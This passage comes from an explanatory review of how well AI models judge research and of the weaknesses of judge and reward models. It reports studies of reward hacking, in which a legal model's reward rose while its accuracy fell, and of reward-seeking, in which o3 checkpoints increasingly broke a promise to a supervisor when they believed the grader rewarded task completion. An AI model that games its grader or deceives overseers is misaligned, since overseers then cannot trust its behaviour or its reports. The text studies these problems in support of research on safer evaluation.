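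These scores don't show how often the models go wrong in ordinary work, because the way the forks were selected favours decisions in which the attractive choice is a mistake. Every fork from a single attempt is a place where an agent chose badly, so a model with similar habits will tend to choose badly too. The first filter also removed forks where the better option sounded better to every judge.

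Pan and colleagues then trained Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, to choose better. They told one copy of the model which direction was right and had it write out its reasoning. A second copy learned to produce the same reasoning without being told the answer. On software tasks outside its training data, its score rose from 30.0% to 47.9%.

The trained model's advice also helped another agent complete new tasks. On 41 software tasks, the agent's success rate rose from 14.6% without advice to 33.7% with it, and to 39.0% when the advice was always correct. But the researchers had found the forks in earlier attempts at the same 41 tasks. The advice therefore included where an important decision would come up and what the main options were, which an adviser on a new project wouldn't know. Some of the improvement probably came from that information rather than from better choices.

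### When people carried out the ideas

All the choices so far concern work with a mechanical score. Most research ideas have no such score, but people can carry them out and judge the finished projects. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas. Each received a randomly assigned idea in their chosen area, written either by a human expert or by a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and spent about 100 hours turning it into a short paper. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from scored the results from 1 to 10. Other reviewers had scored the ideas before anyone carried them out.

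| Average score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas initially scored higher than the human ideas on every measure, but their scores fell significantly further and ended up lower. The final difference wasn't significant when each idea counted once, so the study shows that the AI ideas lost their early lead, but not that the human ideas were better.

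Before anyone ran the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work. One wrote that an AI idea would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed significant improvements. Reviewers of the finished projects could see when a method hardly beat a simple alternative, and they noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements. The AI ideas were also too ambitious to carry out in full. Six of them included studies with human raters, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. Leaving those six out didn't change the conclusions.

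The ideas all concerned ways of prompting language models, and the system that wrote them is now old, so the results may not apply to newer models or other fields. The finding about reviewers matters more here. Reviewers' scores for an idea before and after it was carried out were only weakly correlated in most cases, and for the AI ideas, the higher a proposal scored on excitement, the lower the finished project tended to score. A benchmark that takes its labels from experts' opinions of untested proposals may therefore reward a model for predicting first impressions.

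### Comparing proposals with what people published next

Carrying out research ideas is expensive, so a researcher may instead judge them by what the field does later. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents access to papers published through 2025 in four areas of computer science. The agents wrote more than 90,000 research proposals, which the team compared with papers from 2026.

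A judge model compared ideas by checking whether a proposal and a paper shared the same type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Rare matches counted for more. The 2026 papers matched one another on 11% to 14% of this weighted total, which the researchers call the human level. The AI proposals reached about 18% of that level, or roughly 2% of the total. They did somewhat better on the literature they cited, at 26% of the human level. Each set of 300 proposals had fewer chances to match than the larger set of papers, but the proposals still fell short of the human level when some of the sets were enlarged to the same size.

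The proposals matched the papers on problem and motivation far more often than on approach. In one pair, both addressed the delay caused by fetching parts of a large model from slower memory. The paper's approach was to retrain the model to reuse the parts it already had, while the proposal's was to leave the model unchanged and predict which parts it would need.

It is hard to say that the proposal was worse, because matching what people later published is itself a human standard and gives no credit for a good idea that nobody pursued. Several groups may also publish similar papers because they attended the same conferences or followed the same fashion, which raises the human match rate without showing that the work was good. Zhong and colleagues' results show that matching more human ideas doesn't guarantee better proposals. Llama 4 Scout matched the most of any model, but reviewers gave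 its proposals the lowest ratings.

The researchers therefore had 11 reviewers assess 96 proposals and 96 of the papers without telling them which were which. On a scale from 0 to 100, the papers averaged 49 overall and the proposals 39. The largest gap was in expected success, where the papers averaged 71 and the proposals 50, and it was wider still for proposals that matched no paper. This is better evidence of a weakness than the matching scores. But reviewers labelled 86% of the proposals as AI-written and may have scored them with that in mind, and the six models were mostly small or cheap. Proposals from one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored slightly above the papers for soundness and well above them for contribution.

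Citations, which Tong and colleagues used to train their judge, are another record of what a field did next. *TastyBench* (Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) ranked 38 reinforcement learning papers by how quickly they gained citations, then compared that ranking with one built from a model's choices between pairs of papers. According to *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking had a correlation of 0.525 with the citation ranking, even when the model read each paper's full introduction and methods. Those sections often discuss the results, so the researchers treated 0.525 as a low bar for superhuman taste and concluded that current models didn't have it.

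### Better designs for less valuable questions

Zhong and colleagues conclude that models find the right problems more easily than the right approaches. Research in political science suggests the opposite. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) describes SnyderBench, a test named after the political economist James Snyder, one of Hall's advisers. Hall and Myers gave 19 models summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers and had each model propose 15 new studies of American politics. Doctoral students and AI graders then compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's published work, without knowing which was which.

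For each pair, the graders chose which design would answer its own question more convincingly and which study would teach people more about something important, assuming nobody knew the answers yet. GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time. From January 2026, the designs from almost all new frontier models beat Snyder's more often than not. Early models tended to compare states that adopted a policy with states that didn't, although such states may differ in many other ways. The newer models looked for natural experiments, in which circumstances outside the researcher's control create comparable groups. But the graders mostly found the models' questions less valuable than Snyder's.

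Snyder wrote many of the papers decades ago, so the models could use methods developed since. Nobody carried out the models' designs. A natural experiment can look convincing in a proposal but fail because the data don't exist or the groups turn out to differ. Si and colleagues' results give reason to expect that some of the designs would fail in these ways.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Zhong and colleagues measured how closely an approach resembled one that people later used, while Hall and Myers measured how convincing it was. A model could design an excellent study that nobody else would have designed. Problems are also easier to match than approaches because they are less specific, and the human papers showed the same pattern. Hall and Myers also tested much stronger models.

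### Why models beat experts on some tests and trail on others

A model can learn to recognise faults in research designs from thousands of published methods. The referee objected to our editor's promotions pitch because people who choose to work from home may care less about promotion. The same problem arises in any study in which people choose their own group, whatever the subject, and a model that has learned this can suggest looking for a firm that assigned people at random. General rules help less in judging the value of a question, which depends on what a field already knows and what its members care about.

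There may also be less to learn about what makes a question good. Hall and Myers found no consistent agreement among their human graders about which questions were better. They suggest that question quality in political science may not be a meaningful target, or that people may value a question partly because a person asked it. If so, a model's lower scores would be weak evidence that it lacked judgement. Similar disagreements make it hard to interpret the gap between models and researchers in Baig and colleagues' test of safety proposals.

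Access to results matters as well. A Researcher in TasteVal proposes more than 20 experiments in a typical run, so a bad guess uses up only part of its budget. At a fork in taste-bench, the model gets one choice and no new evidence, and its accuracy falls to chance when the answer depends on work still to come. The human experts in TasteVal also saw their results, so feedback can't by itself explain why the best model beat them. Feedback may be more useful to a Researcher that knows many published recipes and can try them one after another.

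Some comparisons also gave the model and the experts very different preparation. Wen and colleagues' system had learned from 6,000 labelled outcomes in the same format as the test, while the experts had nine minutes and relied on their general experience. The models in *SciPredict* had no such training and did about as well as the experts in that study. An expert who practised on thousands of past pairs, and saw the answer after each one, might improve too.

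Knowing every outcome would not fully settle our editor's choice. Suppose both studies go ahead, and the data show that staff hide bad news mainly from fear of blame and that people who work from home wait eight months longer for promotion. Even if a model had predicted both results and designed both studies well, the editor would still have to decide which finding was more worth knowing.

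## What do judges trained on records get wrong?

If our editor asks a judge model which of the two findings is more worth knowing, the answer might depend on which pitch comes first in the prompt. The editor can easily catch this error by swapping the pitches, as Tong and colleagues did with papers. Errors that come from the records are harder to catch, because developers usually test a judge against more of the same records.

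### Length, formatting and order

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), four language models summarised 200 science articles from the *Guardian*, and four judge models compared the summaries. When a judge picked a winner, it picked the longer summary 74% of the time. After the models rewrote each summary to about a tenth of its article's length, the figure fell to 57%. Some of the original preference may have been justified, because a longer summary can include more facts.

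Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found almost no preference for length. Across 21 judges, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was about 0.01 at most, compared with about 0.25 for Zarei and colleagues' original summaries. Both studies used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-oss 120B as judges, so the choice of judges can't fully explain the difference. The material probably matters more. Zarei and colleagues' summaries were close to paraphrases of each other, so a judge had little except length to distinguish them by.

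People like long answers too, so a fairer test compares the judge's preference for length with theirs. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judge models, GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers 11.3 points more than people did, while the small model Qwen2.5-7B favoured them 1.9 points less.

Developers can also test whether a judge favors style over correctness. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), RM-Bench includes a short version of each answer, a detailed version, and a detailed version with formatting such as headings and bullet points. In the benchmark's hard pairs, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, so a judge that rewards length or formatting does badly. The endogenous reward did no better than guessing on these pairs.

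Position bias remained after Zarei and colleagues controlled for length. When judges had to pick a winner, they contradicted themselves on 24% to 53% of pairs by choosing the same position after the two summaries were swapped. They usually favoured whichever summary was next to the article in the prompt. The researchers then let the judges answer "equal" and had them reflect before choosing, which reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%. The judges became more consistent, but the study had no human verdicts to show whether they also became more accurate.

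Norman and colleagues measured how far each position's share of wins differed from 50%. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.3 for GPT-5.4, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. The last two gave nearly the same verdicts when asked the same question again, so repeating a question doesn't reveal this bias. Long texts may make the bias worse. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 gave contradictory verdicts on 55.6% of the pairs in one dataset.

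### Does a judge favour its own writing?

A judge model that often picks its own answers may be biased, or its answers may be better. Researchers therefore count how often it picks its own answer when that answer is worse. But a judge that couldn't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the right solution, whoever wrote it.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) separated the two explanations by replacing the judge's bad answer with another model's equally bad one. On reading questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers a 33.5% chance of beating the better answer, but gave other models' wrong answers an even higher chance. The researchers attribute an average of 89.6% of the self-preference in four earlier experiments to judges' uncertainty. Some self-preference remained. On general requests, for example, Gemma 2 9B favoured its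 own worse answers over those of other models by 22.9 points.

Precise criteria don't stop judges from favouring their own answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested judges on criteria that a program can check, such as whether an answer contains commas. When an answer failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it if it was their own. On coding problems, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failing programs as those of unrelated models, although 97% of its verdicts were right, so such mistakes were rare. This may be because a model that misreads a problem when writing a program misreads it again when judging. On a medical test with more subjective criteria, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points.

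Choosing a more capable judge doesn't reliably reduce self-preference. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared 20 models on pairs of answers with nearly equal quality scores and found that the stronger models were often no fairer. Having judges compare the answers on one quality at a time reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average.

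Models' preference for model-written text in general may be larger than any added preference for their own. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between descriptions written by people and by models. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones at least 77% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. Beyond this shared preference, models favoured their own text by only about 2 points, which could be chance. The five models date from 2024 or earlier, and Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, so the result bears on his business. If the result holds for newer models, an author who has a chatbot rewrite a pitch could gain an advantage with many AI judges, not just one based on the same chatbot.

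### Failures that nobody published

Suppose that 1,000 research teams ask staff to keep private diaries of the bad news they hide from managers. The method is difficult, and only 100 teams get usable results. Journals publish 80% of the successes and 1% of the failures, so 80 successes and 9 failures are published. A judge trained on those articles would learn that diary studies work about 90% of the time, when the real figure is 10%.

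More articles wouldn't correct this estimate, because the error comes from the way journals select them:

published odds of success = true odds × (share of successes published / share of failures published)

Here the true odds of success are 1 to 9, and journals are 80 times as likely to publish a success as a failure, so the published odds are about 9 to 1. An editor who knew how much more likely successes were to be published could divide the published odds by 80 to recover the true odds, but usually nobody has counted the unpublished failures.

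The judge may still rank methods correctly if journals treat them all alike. The next table adds a second method, surveys, which works half the time.

| 1,000 attempts at each method | Successes published | Failures published | Apparent success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diaries, where 10% succeed | 80 | 9 | 90% |
| Surveys, where 50% succeed and journals publish 1% of failures | 400 | 5 | 99% |
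| Surveys, where 50% succeed and journals publish 20% of failures | 400 | 100 | 80% |

In the last row, survey researchers report their failures more openly, so their method looks worse than one that fails nine times in ten.

These figures are invented, but this kind of selection does happen. In 2014, the political scientists Annie Franco, Neil Malhotra and Gabor Simonovits followed up 221 studies from a programme that kept a list of every study it had run. Studies with strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than studies with null results.

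A list of that kind is also the right test for a judge. A developer can ask the judge to predict the outcome of each listed study, then compare its average prediction with the actual success rate. Grant files, trial registries and laboratory logs could supply both the test and better training data. These records also have gaps, since a researcher who expects a method to fail may never apply for a grant to try it.

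### Unusual work

Records can also undervalue work that they do contain. In 2017, Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan found that papers drawing on unusual combinations of earlier research were more likely than others to end up among the most cited 1%, but less likely to be highly cited in their first few years. These papers also tended to appear in journals with a lower impact factor than expected. A judge trained on early citations or journal tiers could therefore learn to mark down such papers.

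Overall accuracy would barely reflect a judge's errors on unusual work. If 2% of pitches take an unusual approach, a judge that gets all of them wrong can still be right 98% of the time. Training does little to correct these errors because they contribute little to the average loss. A developer has to measure accuracy on unusual work separately, using citations collected over many years.

The bias sometimes favors novelty. In Si and colleagues' experiment, reviewers were initially enthusiastic about AI-written ideas. Sounding new can help a proposal, even though a finished paper that really is unusual may go unread for years.

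### When many models share one standard

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked each of 25 models 50 times to write a metaphor about time. Most of the 1,250 answers were versions of "time is a river", and a smaller group compared time to a weaver. The researchers gave each model 100 open-ended requests and measured how similar its answers were in meaning. On their scale, randomly paired answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82.

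They don't establish the cause, and shared training data could explain much of the similarity. But a judge can reduce variety even when it predicts readers' preferences correctly. Suppose 60% of readers prefer pitches that open with a puzzle and 40% prefer those that open with a finding. A reward model that learns the average preference scores the puzzle higher, so a developer who always keeps the highest-scoring pitch will get only puzzle openings, which 40% of readers like less.

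Judges also do worse when people's tastes differ. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers. Scores from reward models and judge models matched the average ratings less closely when people disagreed or when the answers were of similar quality.

A developer can test for narrowing by comparing the variety of a model's output before and after training. Changing how the model samples its words has only a limited effect on narrowing. Even with a method designed to increase variety, 81% of pairs of answers to the same request had a similarity above 0.7. Training separate judges for readers with different tastes would address the cause more directly, but the developer would need to collect enough labels from each group.

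### Material the judge never saw

A judge that reads only a pitch can't detect that the journal published the same study last year. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested how much such missing information matters by changing only what a judge could read. In one case, an assistant retrieved three passages about building costs, then answered that it couldn't determine the price of adding a second floor to a house. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong in three attempts. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one gave a price range.

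A better judge couldn't make up for missing material. In a test of whether claims agreed with their sources, the best of three judges without the source had a balanced accuracy of 0.587, where 0.5 is chance, while the worst judge with the source scored 0.775.

The researchers then had models revise their answers after reading a judge's feedback. The 1,080 answers were to requests with exact requirements, such as a word limit, and a program checked the result.

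| Feedback before one revision | Requirements met afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| None, and no revision | 84% |
| From a judge that saw only the answer | 70% |
| An instruction to revise, with no feedback | 87% |
| From a judge that also saw the request | 88% |
| A correct list of the failed requirements | 90% |

When the model revised its work using feedback from a judge that saw only the answer, the revised answers met 90 requirements that the originals had missed but failed 331 that the originals had met. In 185 of those 331 cases, the judge's feedback had marked something as wrong that was already right. The other 146 were side effects of other changes. In a smaller set of answers, repeated rounds of revision lowered the share of requirements met from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

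This is an extreme case, since few developers would hide the whole request from a judge. In a more realistic version, the judge saw the request without its detailed requirements, as might happen if they were in a separate set of instructions. One revision based on the judge's feedback still lowered the share of requirements met by 8 points. On factual questions, revising with feedback from a judge that saw the question but not the source lowered accuracy from 77% to 73%. Telling the model to revise without feedback lowered it to 74%, so the feedback may have done little extra harm.

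When the developer knows what the judge is missing, the remedy takes little extra material. A judge given only the most relevant 11% of a source found 98% as many errors as it did with the full source. Kumar and colleagues derived most of their numerical predictions from a general theory of regulation, and most of those predictions failed, so the measurements deserve more weight than the theory.

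### Standards that change after training

In 2019, working from home was a minor topic in management research. The pandemic made it a major one within months, and a judge trained on earlier decisions could not have accounted for the change. By now, editors may have seen so many pitches about it that a new one has to offer more than the early ones did.

Some changes raise or lower the standard for all work without affecting which work is better. A judge's rankings then stay useful, and a modest number of recent decisions may be enough to teach it the new cutoffs. Other changes affect what counts as good. In political science, for example, simple comparisons between states have lost favor relative to natural experiments, so a judge trained on old articles would rank some pairs in the wrong order. Gong and colleagues' test with older articles used tiers, so it couldn't fully separate the two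 kinds of change. Testing the same judge on both recent pairs and recent tiers would help.

Frequent retraining keeps a judge up to date, but it conflicts with using long-term citations to correct the judge's errors on unusual work. A label based on ten years of citations describes a paper that is ten years old. A developer could use old papers to learn which work lasts and recent decisions to learn current standards, though the two will sometimes lead to different judgements.

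Authors can change the standard too. If they learn that a judge rewards pitches that mention natural experiments, many more pitches will mention them, including those without a genuine one. A model trained on the judge's scores adapts in the same way, but much faster.

### What happens when the judge becomes a target

Suppose a judge badly overrates one pitch in every 1,000. An editor who uses it on a few dozen pitches will probably never notice. But if a model writes 1,000 pitches and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them is badly overrated, and the developer may well keep it. Reinforcement learning also makes the model more likely to write that kind of pitch again.

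Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting human ratings throughout training would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised answers against the smaller models, and checked the results with the gold model. The scores from the smaller models kept rising, while those from the gold model rose and then fell. This happened in both reinforcement learning and best-of-N sampling, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes.

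For best-of-N sampling, they found that the change in the gold score approximately followed

R = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The distance d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones. It is the square root of the average of log(π/π₀), the quantity in the penalty that OpenAI used for its summaries. For best-of-N sampling, that average is ln N − (N − 1)/N. With invented constants of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve looks like this:

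| Answers to choose from | Distance d | Change in true quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 2.9 | 0.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.6 | 0.38 |

Choosing from a million answers gives a worse result here than choosing from ten. For reinforcement learning, the fitted formula was R = d(α − β ln d), so R also rises and then falls as d increases.

An imperfect judge doesn't always produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a judge that scores everything too high by the same amount. Its rankings are still correct, so choosing whatever it scores highest does no harm. The damage depends on whether the judge's errors raise the scores of things that a model can learn to do.

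Recent experiments found the same pattern with judges that follow a rubric. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to answer medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini scoring the answers against lists of criteria. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Claude's scores peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising, to 72%. On science questions, Claude's scores fell from 67.5% to about 46%. Claude could be wrong too, but being too strict by a constant amount wouldn't explain why its scores fell.

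Accuracy can begin to decline very early in training. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal model's accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of training, while its reward rose. By the end, its answers were 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. On a larger set of 320 questions, 141 answers had gone from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right.

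### Learning to please the grader

The legal model may have learned only a style that scored well. A model could also learn a more general strategy of identifying what its grader rewards and producing that. The two are hard to tell apart, and a model that does either looks well behaved whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, Apollo Research and OpenAI, July 2026) tests for this by changing what a model believes about its grader. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed the two. If the model follows its grader, the two copies should behave differently in a predictable way.

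The tests used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, but then needed the tool to finish the task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
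| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 points to 78. In tests of coding style, later versions also followed the grader more often, but their response to other authorities changed much less, so a general increase in obedience is an unlikely explanation.

Both sets of documents mention honesty often, which may have made the early version keep its promises more often in both conditions. The results also don't describe the version of o3 that OpenAI released. But they show that this tendency can grow during ordinary training for capability. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, warns that the tendency may be hard to train away, because punishing bad behaviour could simply teach the model more about what graders reward.

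### How far do the remedies go?

Developers can retrain the judge on new labels for the model's current writing. If the model has learned to fill pitches with the phrase "natural experiment", new human ratings of those pitches will train the judge not to treat the phrase as enough for a good pitch. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation, but that each round helps less than the one before. Ye and Benton saw something similar when rewriting their rubrics.

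Using several judges helps when they make different mistakes, but a vote won't correct a bias they all share, such as favouring model-written text. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges from different model families was at least as accurate as its members and less prone to self-preference, though some of that bias remained.

Yang, Guo and colleagues got some of the same benefit from a single judge by ignoring a random 30% to 50% of the rubric at each training step. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion then earns a reward only some of the time. Late in training, Claude's average score on the science questions was 57.4% with half the criteria removed, compared with 50.4% with the full rubric. The score still fell by 16 points from its peak. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubric before training.

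A third approach is to limit the optimisation. Stopping the medical model at step 240 would have kept its best answers, but knowing when to stop required a better judge than the one used in training. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) gives the training judge's score less influence where it seems unreliable. This lowered that score from 0.564 to 0.549 and raised an independent judge's from 0.271 to 0.317, so a developer who looked only at the training score would have rejected the better model.

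Penalising a single feature of answers can cause new problems. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) penalised long answers, and a small Llama model wrote shorter ones. But it also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right, neither of which happened without the penalty. The researchers also reviewed 30 published works on correcting reward models and found that none reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias rather than replaced it with another.

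They also proved that no score on a fixed set of test answers can settle the matter, because training leads a model to write answers unlike those in the set. People therefore need to read what the trained model produces. A small sample can be enough to find a common fault. If 5% of pitches exploit a flaw in the judge, an editor who reads 60 at random has a 95% chance of seeing at least one that does.

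If a judge learned to overrate confident pitches because referees do, a referee who checks its choices will probably miss the flaw and approve of them. If a model adjusts its behaviour to whoever is grading it, it will behave best during checks it can recognise, so checks should look like ordinary use.

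## What does doing the work teach that studying it does not?

Running diary studies teaches a researcher how often they go wrong. A model trained on published articles doesn't learn this, because journals publish few of the failures. Practice may also teach things that even a complete written record could not contain. Psychologists and sociologists have tested this idea on people, with mixed results.

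### Tacit knowledge

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave tacit knowledge its name. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he observed that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, for example, without being able to say how.

Polanyi also wrote about cycling. A cyclist who begins to tip over steers towards the side of the fall, and the turn restores the balance. How sharp the turn must be depends on the speed and the lean:

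1 / r = g tan θ / v²

Here r is the radius of the turn, g is the acceleration due to gravity, θ is the angle of lean and v is the speed. Doubling the speed at the same lean quadruples the radius of the turn. Cyclists manage this without knowing the formula, and memorising it is not enough to keep someone upright on a bicycle.

Other tacit knowledge is easy to pass on once somebody has put it into words. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about specific incidents and identified a range of cues, some of them not yet in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A later project confirmed the cues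 with nurses at another hospital and built a training programme around them.

Choosing between two pitches is probably more like the nurses' task than like cycling, because it produces a verdict, not a movement. An interviewer who asked our editor about particular rejections might learn much of what the editor was responding to. But the interviewers could collect the nurses' cues only because the nurses had already cared for many sick infants and seen what happened to them.

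### Talking like a physicist

The sociologist Harry Collins has spent decades among physicists who study gravitational waves, and by the late 1990s he could discuss their work with them in technical detail without having done any of it. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, call this interactional expertise, which is fluency in a field's language gained by talking with its practitioners for a long time. They distinguish it from contributory expertise, the ability to do the field's work. They accept that conversation can't teach anyone to do the work, but argue that it can teach someone to understand it well enough to make technical judgements as well as a practitioner can.

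If they are right, much expert judgement already works this way. Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, points out that peer reviewers have rarely practised the exact methods they assess. Managers of large scientific projects choose between technologies they don't work on themselves, and technical committees make decisions by talking, not by running experiments.

The main evidence comes from the imitation game, the party game on which Alan Turing based his test for machine intelligence. A judge questions two hidden people, a member of some group and a pretender, and tries to tell them apart. In Collins's own test, a gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions, none of them mathematical. Collins and another physicist answered them, and nine more physicists compared the two sets of answers, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven couldn't tell which was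 which, and the other two took Collins for the physicist.

The researchers also ran the game with larger groups. *The Modified Imitation Game* describes a version for blindness in which the participants sat apart and exchanged text messages. Blind people were much better at passing as sighted than sighted people were at passing as blind, and Collins gives the contrast as 86% to 13%. Blind people spend their lives talking to people who can see, while most sighted people seldom talk to anyone blind. Colour-blind people were also indistinguishable from people with normal colour vision, according to the researchers' account in Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008).

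These results are encouraging for language models, which learn mostly from language. But Collins and Evans have in mind long immersion in a community's conversation. Collins ranks reading a field's journals without such contact well below it, because specialists ignore some published papers that an outsider can't tell from the rest by reading them. A model trained on referees' reports and researchers' messages might learn some of what specialists know about these papers, though people may never write down the most damaging things they say about a paper.

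In 2016, Collins called fluent speech "a distant dream" for computers, which was too pessimistic. Language models have since become fluent, which is a reason to be careful with the imitation game as evidence. The game tests whether answers sound right to practitioners, and a person or a model could pass it without being right about anything uncertain.

An argument in 2000 between Collins and Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO gravitational-wave project, illustrates the difference. Collins said physicists didn't yet understand noise well enough to build detectors with arms four kilometres long. Barish replied that a prototype with 40-metre arms could already measure small enough movements, and that the same precision over arms a hundred times as long would make the instrument a hundred times as sensitive. Collins could follow the reasoning and object to it, but he had taken his case from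 a disaffected LIGO scientist, so contributory experts disagreed too. The matter was settled only by building the detectors, which reached their planned sensitivity a few years later.

Collins and Evans also think interactional expertise may fade or become distorted without continued contact with practitioners. A person who has never held a racket might learn to talk about tennis as well as a player does, but there would be no such talk to learn from if nobody played.

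### When experience teaches and when it doesn't

Practitioners don't always learn from practice either. Klein had spent a career studying experts with impressive intuition, such as commanders of firefighting crews, while Kahneman had spent one documenting intuitive mistakes. They expected to disagree about when to trust an expert's intuition but settled on two conditions:

1. The environment must be regular enough to provide reliable cues about what will happen.
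2. The expert must have had the chance to learn those cues, through long practice with prompt and clear feedback.

Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus since the 1990s that people develop expertise in decisions only under particular conditions. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by James Shanteau that found real expertise in chess masters, test pilots, livestock judges and grain inspectors, but poor performance in experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, personnel selectors and college admissions officers. An admissions officer never sees how the rejected applicants would have done, whereas a fire commander soon sees whether a building collapses.

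Our editor's position is much closer to the admissions officer's, so it isn't surprising that Gong and colleagues found no link between editors' experience and their accuracy. The feedback an editor does get may also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid and checked these hunches by feeling the patients' tongues. The hunches came true because the physician didn't wash between patients and so spread the disease. Similarly, if publication in a journal doubles a paper's citations, an editor who accepts papers by tossing a coin will see them get twice as many citations as equally good papers that were rejected and published elsewhere, and may conclude that the choices were excellent.

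Experts can't reliably detect this problem from how sure they feel. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt certain he knew how each would turn out. Feedback from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no value, but he still felt certain.

The same person may have good intuition for one part of a job and poor intuition for another. A researcher can learn within days whether a questionnaire works, but may need a decade to learn whether the research question behind it was worth asking. Practice should therefore improve researchers' study designs faster than their choice of problems.

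### Players and spectators

Sport lets researchers compare people who do something with people who only watch it. In *Action anticipation and motor resonance in elite basketball players* (2008), Aglioti, Cesari and colleagues showed clips of free throws to ten professional players, ten expert watchers (five coaches and five sports journalists) and ten students who had never played. The players and expert watchers both spent seven or eight hours a week on basketball. Each clip stopped at one of ten points between 0.43 and 1.62 seconds into the throw, and the viewer answered "in", "out" or "I don't know". Half the shots went in.

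| Group | Right | Wrong | Didn't know | Right, when they gave an answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Players | 66.7% | 3.8% | 29.5% | 95% |
| Coaches and journalists | 43.8% | 16.9% | 39.3% | 72% |
| Novices | 40.4% | 10.2% | 49.4% | 80% |

The players were also faster. Their correct answers outnumbered their "don't knows" from 0.57 seconds, before the ball left the shooter's hand at 0.78 seconds. The coaches and journalists reached that point at 0.71 seconds and the novices at 0.78. The last column, calculated from the other figures, suggests that years of watching had made the coaches and journalists more willing to answer without making their answers more reliable. However, their error rate could be higher than the novices' only by chance.

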